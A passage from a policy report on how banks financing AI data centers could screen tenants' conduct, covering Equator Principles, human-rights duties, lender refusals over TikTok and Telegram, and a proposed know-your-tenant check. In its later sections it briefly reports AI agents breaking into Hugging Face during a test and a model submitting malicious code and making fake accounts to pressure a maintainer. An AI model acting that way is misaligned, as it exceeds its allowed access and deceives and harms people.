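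IFC also tells borrowers to consider "unplanned but predictable developments" that a project causes later or in another place. This most naturally means something like a settlement growing up beside a new road, though a generous reading could include the misuse of a model. Even then, it would be hard to say whether any one data center caused the misuse, because a dozen might have helped to train and run the same model.

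Supply-chain review covers the companies that sell to the project, so it misses the tenant, which is the project's customer. IFC's rules apply where the borrower can reasonably exercise control, and IFC training slides limit the subjects to child and forced labor, serious safety problems and the loss of natural habitat. Arup likewise discusses the minerals and labor that go into the servers. A supply-chain review would make more sense on a loan to Anthropic itself, but then Nexus would be the supplier being reviewed.

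IFC's rule on third parties fits the relationship better. If a third party's actions create risks in the area a project affects, the borrower has to address those risks as far as its control and influence allow. IFC's *Guidance Note 1* mentions regulators, contractors, suppliers and the operators of associated facilities as possible third parties, and Arup applies the idea to tenants. If a tenant's machines threatened the local water supply, the landlord, as borrower, would have to do what it could to reduce the risk. The rule would give the landlord no similar duty over a dangerous AI model, because most of the danger would lie outside the area the project affects.

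This emphasis on local harm has exceptions. Carbon dioxide from a gas plant in Texas warms the whole planet, so most of the people it hurts live nowhere near the plant. Members added emissions estimates and reporting to the Equator Principles in 2013, and assessments of climate risk and human rights in 2020. They could add the conduct of AI tenants in the same way, and the distance of the harm would not be a good reason to refuse.

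The difficulty of measurement would be a better reason. Engineers can estimate how many tons of carbon dioxide one site emits, but there is no accepted way to divide a model's risks among the sites that trained it and the sites that run it. A lender could avoid this problem by assessing the AI company once and using the result for every site the company rents. That is easier in a separate know-your-tenant check than in an assessment of one campus.

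IFC is revising its standards and expects to open public consultation in January 2027, which would be a chance to raise the subject. In an April 2026 summary of feedback from civil-society groups, IFC (2026) listed climate, biodiversity, mining, disability, Indigenous peoples and public consultation, but not AI or digital technology. The list is only a snapshot, so others may have raised AI elsewhere. An AI provision would probably influence Equator members, which still use the IFC standards as their benchmark, according to Equator Principles (2025). For a loan in the United States, though, the provision would be guidance unless the bank chose to require it.

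### When a lender shares responsibility for harm

Member banks also promise to carry out human-rights checks that follow the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. These principles cover a broader range of parties, and a company's responsibilities under them depend on its connection to the harm.

A company that causes harm should stop and help remedy it. One that contributes to harm should stop contributing, use whatever influence it has to reduce any remaining harm, and share in the remedy. A company that is directly linked to harm through its operations, products or services, but has not contributed to it, should use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm and, if that fails, consider ending the relationship. It has no duty to provide a remedy, though it may choose to help.

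Suppose a government uses an AI company's system to track dissidents, and the system runs in a data center that a bank financed. The bank didn't cause the tracking, but it is probably directly linked to it because its loan paid for the data center, even if it has no contract with the AI company. Whether the bank contributed is harder to say. Under advice the UN human rights office gave in 2017, the answer depends largely on what the bank knew, or should have known, and what it then did. A bank may be contributing if it finances a project with clear risks and takes no steps to have its client reduce them, or if it learns of continuing harm and does nothing for long enough.

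A bank that asks no questions may still bear that responsibility if it should have known about the tenant's plans, for example because they were widely reported.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses the same three connections in its 2022 guidance on project and asset finance. A contribution to harm counts only if it is substantial, which may include making it easier for someone else to do harm or giving them an incentive to do it. Because the guidance covers asset finance, it suits loans for chips better than the Equator Principles do. It covers the environment, labor and consumers as well as human rights. In 2023, governments updated the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies to include harm from developing, financing, selling and using technology. This comes close to recommending that lenders consider what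 their borrowers' technology does.

Model safety fits these standards better than it fits the IFC definitions. People have a right to life wherever they live, and companies are supposed to consider potential harm as well as actual harm. Under the UN principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they would affect and how hard they would be to undo. A careless model release that might help someone start an epidemic would rank high on all three. Ranking harms by severity is nearly the opposite of the credit department's approach, in which a tiny chance of disaster barely changes the expected loss.

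In practice, members pass much of the work to the borrower. The Equator Principles' *Implementation of Human Rights Assessments* (2020) calls for the borrower to carry out and document human-rights checks, in as much depth as the project's risks justify. At Hubbard, Nexus, a property developer, would have to assess the human-rights risks of the company whose rent it needs. It lacks the expertise to do this well and has little reason to try.

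If a borrower finds no human-rights risks, a bank could at least require an explanation. The 2020 rules allow it to ask how the borrower reached that conclusion and which groups it considered. Most landlords could honestly answer only that they considered the neighbors and the construction workers, which would show the bank that they had left out people affected by the tenant's conduct.

BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, argued in 2016 that banks should treat an impact assessment as only one part of their own checks, and that they also need a process for remedying harm they cause or contribute to. The Equator rules require the borrower to run a complaints process for people affected by the project, but expressly give outsiders no rights against the bank. The UN and OECD standards aren't legally binding either, though governments that follow the OECD guidelines must maintain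 an office that hears complaints about companies and can offer mediation.

### Exclusion lists

Arup leaves screening of the data center's purpose to each bank's own lists. Banks keep an exclusion list of what they won't finance, such as certain weapons, and a sensitive-industry list of what they will finance only after extra review.

Some public lenders publish their exclusion lists, but the older ones are of little use for screening AI tenants. IFC's list dates from 2007 and covers weapons, tobacco and gambling, among other things, but has no entry for AI or surveillance. The European Investment Fund supports lending to smaller companies and invests in venture funds. In 2010, its restricted sectors included research on software intended for illegally entering computer networks or downloading data. A data-center lender could copy that wording, but it would catch only tenants who meant to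 break the law.

Surveillance is harder to put on a list because some of it is legitimate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Navigating the surveillance technology ecosystem*, a guide for shareholders, says that some of the technology can serve police and national security under proper oversight, but that much of it helps governments violate rights. A lender that followed this reasoning would need to know who the customer was and who supervised it.

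Carelessness is even harder to screen for, because exclusion lists sort companies by line of business, which careful and reckless AI developers share. A bank that excluded all AI developers would give up much of its data-center lending and would not reward careful companies. A sensitive-industry list is more promising. If a bank added large AI developers to it, a specialist would review every loan that depends on one before approval and could consider the developer's conduct.

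Separate lists would also produce uneven results. Two banks on the same loan might disagree about the tenant, and a developer whose tenant one bank objected to could try another. Equator members have to make these decisions independently, and their competition-law policy forbids them to propose a collective boycott of any client, sector or project.

### Lenders outside the principles

The Equator Principles apply only to lenders that have signed up, and several of the biggest data-center lenders have left. JPMorgan, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America had left by March 2024 (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). All four said the principles would continue to inform their work. They left after changes to the group's governance and membership rules, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental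 and social standards group*.

Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) pointed out that Citi had been a founding member of the Equator Principles. Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada were still members at the time. BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) counted 126 members in June 2026, down from 138 before a wave of departures in 2024, many of them by American members.

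A bank that has left but remains "informed by" the principles may still review loans in much the same way. But only members must commission an independent review of how they apply the principles at least every three years and publish a summary, so outsiders have less information about what a former member checks.

Members' own reports also contain little information about data centers. The 2025 figures in Equator Principles' *Société Générale (2025)* sort the bank's advisory work into mining, infrastructure, oil and gas, power, and "others." Five of its twelve mandates were in infrastructure, and any of those might have been for data centers.

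Lenders that have adopted the Equator Principles often take part in the same deals as lenders that have not. In CoreWeave's 2025 loan, MUFG, BBVA and Société Générale lent alongside JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. Equator Principles' *Our Strategy* shows MUFG and BBVA helping to run the framework in 2026. When a loan falls within the principles' scope, a member may lend only if the project meets them. Because the whole group is financing the same project, one member's requirements can affect the entire loan. A borrower that wants to avoid those requirements can look for a group with no members, or for a private credit fund that has not joined.

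Banks that aren't members can also take an interest in what goes on inside a data center. Citi and JPMorgan had already left when they added chip-export terms to the Bridge Data Centres loan.

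## Have lenders refused a data center because of its tenant?

Some lenders have turned down data centers because of who the tenant was, mostly for geopolitical reasons. The Financial Times' *Data centre deals attract billions despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) describes the best-documented cases, three projects in Europe whose tenants put off some lenders and investors. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the deals and did not identify the lenders that declined.

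A developer that one lender turned down could ask many others. In 2026, investors had put $58 billion into 42 data-center deals by June, up from $34 billion in 34 deals at the same point in 2025.

### TikTok in Norway

Some potential lenders refused to finance a 90-megawatt data-center campus near Hamar, Norway, because its tenant was the video app TikTok. They cited data privacy and the unpredictability of relations with China, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has its headquarters. Green Mountain, a data-center company owned by the Israeli property firm Azrieli Group, built the campus.

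The privacy objection is a little odd, because a lender that cared only about users' privacy might have wanted the campus built. According to Green Mountain, TikTok is the sole tenant and uses the campus to store and process the data of 175 million European users. TikTok has been moving this data to Europe to keep people in China from accessing it. Perhaps the lenders doubted that local storage would work, or didn't want to be associated with TikTok. But a lender that screens tenants by name can turn down a project meant to reduce the harm it is worried about.

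ByteDance reportedly set its own condition that no US investors or banks take part in the 2024 financing. A spokesperson responded that ByteDance works with American and other financial institutions around the world, including on data-center projects, but did not explicitly deny that the company made the demand in Norway.

Green Mountain still got its loan. Its law firm, DLA Piper (2025), confirmed that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, led the €371 million deal. The Financial Times lists three other participants: Nomura of Japan, Patrizia of Germany and Kommunalkredit of Austria. The absence of American lenders fits the reported demand, but they might also have stayed away by choice.

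The terms were fairly strict. Azrieli Group's *Immediate Report regarding Entry into an Agreement for Finance* (2024) describes a five-year, non-recourse loan capped at half the project's value. The interest rate is 4.3 percentage points above EURIBOR, a benchmark rate for euro loans. Green Mountain's subsidiary must also pay 2.5% of the original loan at the end of the term, which adds about half a percentage point a year to the loan's cost.

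It's hard to tell whether TikTok made the loan more expensive. When Green Mountain refinanced its three other Norwegian data centers in January 2026, the lender allowed debt of up to 65% of their value, according to Azrieli Group's *Entry into a financing agreement for refinancing an existing loan* (2026). But three sites are probably safer collateral than one campus with a single customer, regardless of who that customer is.

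The following month, Azrieli signed a non-binding term sheet for another Norwegian campus, which will serve a different customer. Azrieli Group's *Signing of a Mandate Letter and a Non-Binding Term Sheet* (2026) describes a senior loan of up to €925 million, and Calcalist's *Azrieli seeks €1 billion partner for Green Mountain* reports that the campus is expected to cost about €1 billion. That share of cost isn't really comparable to the TikTok loan's share of value, although it looks far more generous, because a finished data center with a long contract can be worth much more than it cost to build.

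Green Mountain's delays at Hamar also gave lenders a reason to be careful that was unrelated to China. In July 2024, the company was still handing over the first 30 megawatts, and the delay had given TikTok a right to end the contract. Azrieli Group's *Immediate Report of Updates in the Data Center Segment* (2024) rated the chance that TikTok would use this right as low, partly because TikTok was still installing equipment.

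Before paying out, the lenders required Green Mountain to deliver all 90 megawatts. They also required an amendment to TikTok's contract and a separate agreement among TikTok, the lenders and the borrower. TikTok and Green Mountain's subsidiary signed the amendment on January 14, 2025, and the lenders lent the money on February 6, according to Azrieli Group's *Quarterly Report Q1/2025* (2025). Azrieli mentioned no promises about data or content. Still, the lenders got a very large tenant to sign an agreement with them, and nobody has reported a similar agreement at Hubbard.

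TikTok may have caused Azrieli more trouble with equity investors. In January 2024, Azrieli announced that it would look for an investment partner for Green Mountain, but it later froze the search. Some market participants told Calcalist that the TikTok contract had worried potential investors, but the company denied any connection. After signing enough other customers to make TikTok a smaller part of the business, Azrieli hired Goldman Sachs to restart the search.

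### TikTok in Finland

DayOne, a Singapore-based developer that began as the overseas arm of the Chinese operator GDS, is building data centers in the Finnish towns of Lahti and Kouvola. Some investors balked at its Finnish project for the same reasons as in Norway. DayOne, Green Mountain and Green Mountain's four lenders declined to comment.

DayOne also raised money, announcing a €500 million facility in December 2025 from the investment firm Brookfield and an unnamed sovereign investor (DayOne, 2025). The parties could agree to expand it to €1 billion. The debt is mezzanine, so it ranks below senior loans but above the owners' shares. Clifford Chance (2026), the law firm that advised Brookfield, describes it as a seven-year holding-company loan secured by DayOne's Finnish business.

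This money was probably expensive. Nikkei Asia's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated* reports, citing bankers, that HoldCo loans tend to cost two to three percentage points more than ordinary project debt in Asia. But developers with uncontroversial tenants also use HoldCo loans, so DayOne might have borrowed this way even if every bank had accepted TikTok as a tenant.

w.media's *TikTok doubles down on Finland with second €1 billion data center* (2026) reported that TikTok first confirmed publicly in April 2026 that it would use the Lahti site. Brookfield probably asked about tenants before it lent, so the date of the confirmation doesn't suggest that it was unaware of TikTok's plans. The Financial Times gives no dates for the refusals in Finland, so Brookfield may have committed its money before or after other lenders refused.

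### Telegram near Amsterdam

Switch Datacenters, a Dutch company, had been trying for more than a year to raise new money for a data center on the outskirts of Amsterdam. Some investors resisted because one of its tenants is the messaging app Telegram. They worried about Telegram's content moderation, who was using the app and its owner's alleged links to Russia. Two years earlier, France had opened an investigation into whether Telegram had failed to moderate criminal activity, including drug trafficking and terrorism.

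Telegram called the allegations about Russia "absurd." A spokesperson said Russia had blocked the app, brought criminal charges against its founder and fined it for refusing to remove criticism of the government. Telegram also said its staff and automated tools remove millions of pieces of harmful public content a day. Switch did not respond to the newspaper.

The Telegram case is the closest reported case to a refusal over tenant conduct. Content moderation is part of how Telegram runs its service, and a lender could ask an AI company almost the same question about who uses its service. But the lenders' motives are unclear. An official investigation can lead to fines or restrictions, so some lenders may have cared about drug trafficking mainly because it could affect Telegram's ability to pay rent.

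As of June 2026, the asset manager ESR was in talks with Switch about providing debt or equity. According to one person familiar with the talks, ESR had also been concerned about Telegram but was reassured because Telegram's lease could end within a few years and Switch could find another tenant. ESR declined to comment.

ESR's way out would be hard to copy at a data center built for one AI company, because lenders on such projects want a long lease that is hard to exit, and that lease would also tie them to a tenant whose conduct they dislike. ESR also needed only to be able to replace Telegram, not to get it to improve its moderation.

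### Chinese users and restricted chips in Southeast Asia

Vivian Wong, an analyst at the research firm DC Byte, told Nikkei Asia that banks in Southeast Asia fear that potential Chinese users of the data centers they finance might be unable to get advanced AI chips. A company without those chips has little use for a building designed to hold them, so it might give up its contract.

Banks in the region have tightened their lending standards, partly because they are uneasy about relying on customers' credit ratings and about how few big customers there are. They now have to do more checks on each project, and they ask for more of the space to be let before they approve a loan. Meanwhile, private investors were finding the returns hard to resist, according to Gary Goh, who runs a data-center advisory firm in Kuala Lumpur.

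In a related case, a landlord dropped a tenant without a lender's involvement. In March 2025, the Malaysian developer Exsim ended its data-center contract with Aperia Cloud Services after Singapore charged two Aperia executives with criminal conspiracy and fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the executives had misled suppliers about who would use servers containing Nvidia chips. Singapore was also investigating whether restricted chips had benefited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

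Exsim said it had paid for the data center entirely with its own money and expected to fill it. It acted on allegations about how a tenant got its chips, before any reported conviction. Doing so was probably easier without a loan to repay, since lenders usually want a say before a borrower gives up an important lease.

### What the lenders objected to

The reported reasons fall into four groups: ownership, legal exposure, data privacy and conduct. Several cases belong in more than one.

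| Data center | Reported concern | Type of reason | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green Mountain, Norway | TikTok's data privacy and relations with China | Privacy, ownership | €371 million loan from other lenders |
| DayOne, Finland | The same | Privacy, ownership | €500 million from Brookfield and a sovereign investor |
| Switch, Netherlands | Telegram's alleged Russian links, moderation and users | Ownership, conduct, perhaps legal exposure | Talks with ESR as of June 2026 |
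| Southeast Asian sites | Chinese users' access to chips | Legal exposure, ownership | Stricter bank checks |
| Exsim, Malaysia | Fraud charges against Aperia executives | Legal exposure, conduct | Landlord ended the contract, with no lender involved |

Ownership comes up most often, but Chinese ownership alone doesn't seem to deter lenders. Several lenders told the Financial Times that Alibaba, a longer-established Chinese technology company, is a stable and popular tenant. Lenders may be reacting to how much political trouble a company attracts, which would depend partly on its conduct but also on its fame and on disputes between governments.

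In the TikTok cases, the worry about data privacy seems to be at least partly about what China's government might demand. TikTok could improve how it stores and protects its users' information and still be unable to satisfy a lender worried about those demands. An AI company could do much more about a lender's complaint that it tests its models badly, so a refusal on those grounds would be more likely to change the company's conduct.

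Some American lenders have financed office towers where TikTok is a tenant. Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America agreed to lend $1.3 billion on a Times Square tower where it is the largest tenant. CommercialSearch's *Durst Secures $1.3B Loan for One Five One Tower in Times Square* mentions a $50 million provision tied to potential US restrictions on the app. Blackstone and New York Life lent $238 million on a tower near Seattle where TikTok rents seven floors, according to CommercialSearch's *Kemper Secures $238M Refi for Seattle-Area Tower*. Office lenders have less reason than data-center lenders to worry about where an app keeps its users' data, but they still have to worry about the rent if a government bans the app.

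Banks can also attach conditions to a loan when a tenant worries them. Citi and JPMorgan included terms on chip-export rules in their loan to Bridge Data Centres, an operator that has ByteDance as a major tenant. The banks may have had legal reasons for adding the terms, but the borrower still had to comply with them. A lender that refuses the loan has no contract through which to influence the tenant.

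The refusals in Norway and Finland don't seem to have stopped either developer from building. They may have delayed the developers or raised their interest rates, but nobody has reported by how much.

### Refusals over AI development

Neither the Financial Times article nor the Nikkei Asia article reports a lender refusing a data center because of how its tenant develops or tests AI. Both articles are mainly about geopolitics and construction costs, so this is weak evidence that no lender has done so. Developers seeking financing have little reason to announce that a bank disliked their tenant, and the European refusals became public only because people spoke to a newspaper anonymously.

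Lenders have been cautious about at least one project linked to an AI developer, but apparently for financial reasons. *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, October 2026) reported high interest rates and a credit-rating provision on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, and described both as signs of lenders' nervousness. A careless model release would trigger a credit-rating provision only if it damaged someone's finances.

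xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, would be a better test, because it has faced controversies over both the gas turbines at its data centers and the images its AI generates. Ordinary environmental screening covers turbines, while image generation is a matter of tenant conduct. If lenders had asked for changes to the turbines and ignored the images, that would suggest they cared about harm to outsiders but only looked for it at the site. Neither article discusses xAI, so how its lenders responded remains an open question.

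## What would a know-your-tenant check on an AI company examine?

A lender would need to know how a tenant behaves before it could refuse a loan, or attach conditions to one, over the tenant's conduct. A know-your-tenant check could find this out in four steps, by establishing who will use the computing power, whether they can legally use it, what they will use it for, and how carefully they develop and control their AI.

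Doing the steps in this order saves money. A compliance officer with company registers and sanctions lists can do most of the first two in a few days, and a bad enough finding ends the inquiry before the last step, which needs specialists and a lot of judgment.

### Earlier plans to check who uses computing power

American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns them, look more closely at risky ones and report suspicious activity to the government. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government put similar duties on companies that rent out computing power for AI.

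The checks would start once a customer used more than a set amount of computing, at first roughly what it took to train models like GPT-4. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the total without looking at the customer's data. The provider would verify the customer's directors and owners, get a general description of what the computing was for, look into anyone the customer sublet the computing to, and keep watching for changes. It would report customers that matched a government list of warning signs, such as funding from an unclear source. If the government made AI companies' safety commitments mandatory, Egan and Heim thought providers could also check that a customer was meeting them before giving it access.

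A lender could ask most of these questions, but from a weaker position. A cloud provider can see how many chips each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time, while a bank lending to the landlord can do neither.

Banking history also suggests that lenders might neglect a voluntary check. Egan and Heim write that US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

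In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed part of this idea: American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies objected to the cost and argued that sophisticated attackers would fool them with fake identities, The Record reported. The part about AI training rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that March, and no final version seems to have followed.

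Lawmakers then focused on Chinese companies that use American chips remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such use, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate's version mentioned training models that could help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, which comes closer to examining a tenant's conduct, though only for foreign users. A second bill, introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). American law has moved toward checking who uses the chips, but mostly by nationality.

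### Step one: who will use the building?

The lender starts with the company that signs the lease. It works upward to the owners and downward to whoever uses the machines.

Egan and Heim use the US definition of a "beneficial owner," a person who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it in some other way. The substantial-control test matters for AI companies because some have unusual structures. For example, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. A lender that searched only for the largest shareholders could miss how much power the foundation has.

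Working down from the tenant, the lender asks about subtenants and cloud customers, which is how it would find Anthropic at the sites that Fluidstack leases. The search needs a limit, because the final user of Anthropic's computing power is in some sense a person using Claude. It could sensibly stop at the company that decides which models run on the machines. On a site with many cloud customers, the lender could name only those that use more than, say, a tenth of the capacity.

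The check should also compare the tenant's answers with other records, because a dishonest tenant could mislead a bank as Aperia's executives allegedly misled their suppliers. Chip orders, power contracts and guarantees may name the real user. At Hubbard, Google's guarantee would lead a lender to Anthropic, even though the state's register did not.

Some lenders would also want to know about the landlord's contractors, because a maintenance firm with a key to the server hall could matter more than a shareholder with 5% of the tenant. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, describes American data centers as unusually attractive to foreign adversaries because they hold sensitive data and restricted chips and depend on control systems that an attacker could manipulate.

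### Step two: sanctions and export controls

The lender checks the names from step one against the sanctions lists. It must also add up the stakes held by listed owners, because US sanctions cover any company in which listed people together own at least half. If one sanctioned investor holds 30% of a tenant and another holds 25%, the sanctions apply to the tenant even though its own name is on no list.

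According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally buy. An export-control rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows this gap. A company now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide significant computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

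The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance," which combines the speed of all the chips. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, a small part of a modern AI data center. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators must add up capacity across linked sites and that a later change of customer can also trigger the rule. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. A bank that finished this step in October for a loan on a foreign site with ByteDance as the tenant would have to redo it now.

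The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to evade existing restrictions. The rule has little bearing on an American company renting a campus in Texas, so that company should pass step two quickly.

When a tenant passes, the lender learns almost nothing about how careful the company is, because the rule depends on where it has its headquarters. The rule also formally abolished a January 2025 export category for AI model weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce. A lender therefore can't rely on that category to make a tenant guard its weights.

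### Step three: what will the machines do?

A data center can train new models, serve finished ones to customers, or switch between the two. The lender wants to know which because the dangers differ. Training may produce a model with dangerous abilities, so the lender would ask how the company tests new models and protects their weights. Serving gives outsiders access to a model, so the lender would ask who the customers are and what the company does when a customer misuses the model.

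The form needs a third box, for testing and internal use. The first two would not have covered one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Tenants' answers are hard to verify, since a lender can't tell from a cluster's power use what the cluster is doing. Egan and Heim add that with some cloud services, the provider is technically unable to see a customer's data. They suggest looking at the type of cluster, how the chips connect to each other, and the pattern of chip-hours. A lender's engineer could inspect the connections during construction. A site without fast links among thousands of chips probably can't train one very large model, but a site with them can be used for that or other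 work.

The answer can also go out of date quickly. California's main AI safety law applies to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice:

**10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

A tenant could start and finish such a training run between two quarterly reports to its lender. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to watch for this, for example by noticing when a customer that promised only to serve models has usage that looks like training. A lender would have to get this information from the tenant or the neocloud, and whether it can depends on the contracts.

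### Step four: how does the tenant behave?

AI companies publish a lot about their own safety. Few lenders have staff who could judge this material, so most would depend heavily on checks by others.

| Evidence | What it shows | Who checks it | What outsiders may not see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework (California, and New York from 2027) | The company's own rules for testing and securing models | The company; the state can penalize violations | Trade secrets and security details |
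| Incident reports to those states | Serious failures, soon after they happen | State officials receive them | In California, the reports themselves |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | An outsider's yearly review | An independent auditor | Unclear before the first audits |
| White House accord audit | Whether the company's controls work | An auditor the company hires | Possibly the whole report |
| EU code of practice | How the company assesses and limits severe risks | The EU's AI Office, and often outside evaluators | Most of what the company files |
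| System card | Test results for one model | Mostly the company, with some outside testers | Details that could help an attacker |
| METR assessment | An outside group's findings from inside the company | METR | Whatever the company redacts |
| Court filings | Allegations and sometimes internal documents | The court, eventually | Sealed material |

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A lender can compare what the company promised in its framework with what it later did.

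Incident reports would be more revealing if lenders could read them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, whose law takes effect on January 1, 2027. But California exempts the reports from its public-records law and publishes only anonymous summaries, so a lender can't tell how many reports its tenant has filed, if any. California also defines incidents narrowly. Its definition covers loss of control that kills or injures someone, for instance, but might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The lender would do better to ask the tenant for a list of incidents under a broader definition.

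New York's oversight office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises state-chartered banks. That could eventually help bank supervisors learn about AI companies, though it gives the banks no right to the information.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, after the first building at Hubbard should be finished, so a bank deciding on the Hubbard loan in 2026 could not have used one.

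The White House accord will produce auditors sooner. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed it in September 2026. Each promised to set up internal controls and hire an independent auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of its board will evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding," meaning that nobody can enforce it in court.

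*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each must hire its auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. A lender that asked in early January might get the name of an audit firm before the standards for the audit were settled. Even a finished report would mainly cover whether a company's own controls worked as intended, which can be true of weak controls.

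Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is a fair one for lenders too. A bank reading a company's accounts relies on accounting standards that took decades to develop, and AI auditors have nothing comparable yet. The accord also doesn't bind Microsoft, Amazon, or neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack.

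Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess severe risks before releasing a model and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. A lender can therefore see some of what they have promised, but most of the evidence about whether they keep those promises stays with the AI Office.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are easier to get and often contain unflattering results. Their main weakness is that the company chooses most of the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined internal data and systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its reports are probably the best public evidence for a lender, even though the companies decide how much access to give and can redact what METR publishes.

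A lender should read court filings against the company, and the company's replies, without waiting for a ruling. The filings come from people with a reason to make the company look bad, but state investigators can demand documents that no lender or evaluator could get.

### Three tiers

The tiers below illustrate how a lender could decide what to do with this information. No lender is known to use them. A "serious incident" here means that the company's AI or weak security harmed outsiders, or that someone stole its model weights.

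| Tier | Criteria | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Steps one and two are clean. In the past year, an outside group with inside access has assessed the company's conduct. For any serious incident in the past two years, there is a public account and an outsider has confirmed the fix. | Lend, and repeat the check each year |
| Middle | Steps one and two are clean, but the company misses another criterion for the low tier. | Specialist review, with questions to the tenant about each gap |
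| High | There is an unresolved sanctions or export problem, the tenant won't identify its main users, or there is good evidence that it misled the public or officials about safety. | No loan unless a senior committee approves it and records why |

Because the low tier requires an outside assessment, a company can't reach it by keeping assessors out. Without that requirement, a secretive company with no published failures would score better than one that invited METR in and let it report problems. However, terms like "good evidence" and "confirmed the fix" leave room for argument, as the records of Anthropic and OpenAI show.

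### Anthropic

The first two steps are simple at Hubbard, where Anthropic holds the leases directly. Google's chips can both train and serve models, so for step three the lender would have to ask which Anthropic intends to do there, and whether it will also test models there.

Step four is harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) drew on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the main reason was probably AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

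That is a plausible reason for the redactions, and METR saw the evidence before reaching its conclusion. But METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On November 10, Anthropic stated in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold for AI-driven progress in its safety policy. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than to what it had observed in current ones.

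There was also an incident in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic responded with its own assessment, which called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty." The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, a configuration customers would not ordinarily have.

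A lender should also ask about ordinary security. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026) reports that a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into those systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said that the intruders did not reach model weights, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger and broken the rules for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

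### OpenAI

For CoreWeave's 2025 loan, a lender would have to look beyond the borrower to identify OpenAI, which could use the machines to train, test or serve models. The lender would confirm where the machines are, then spend most of its time on step four.

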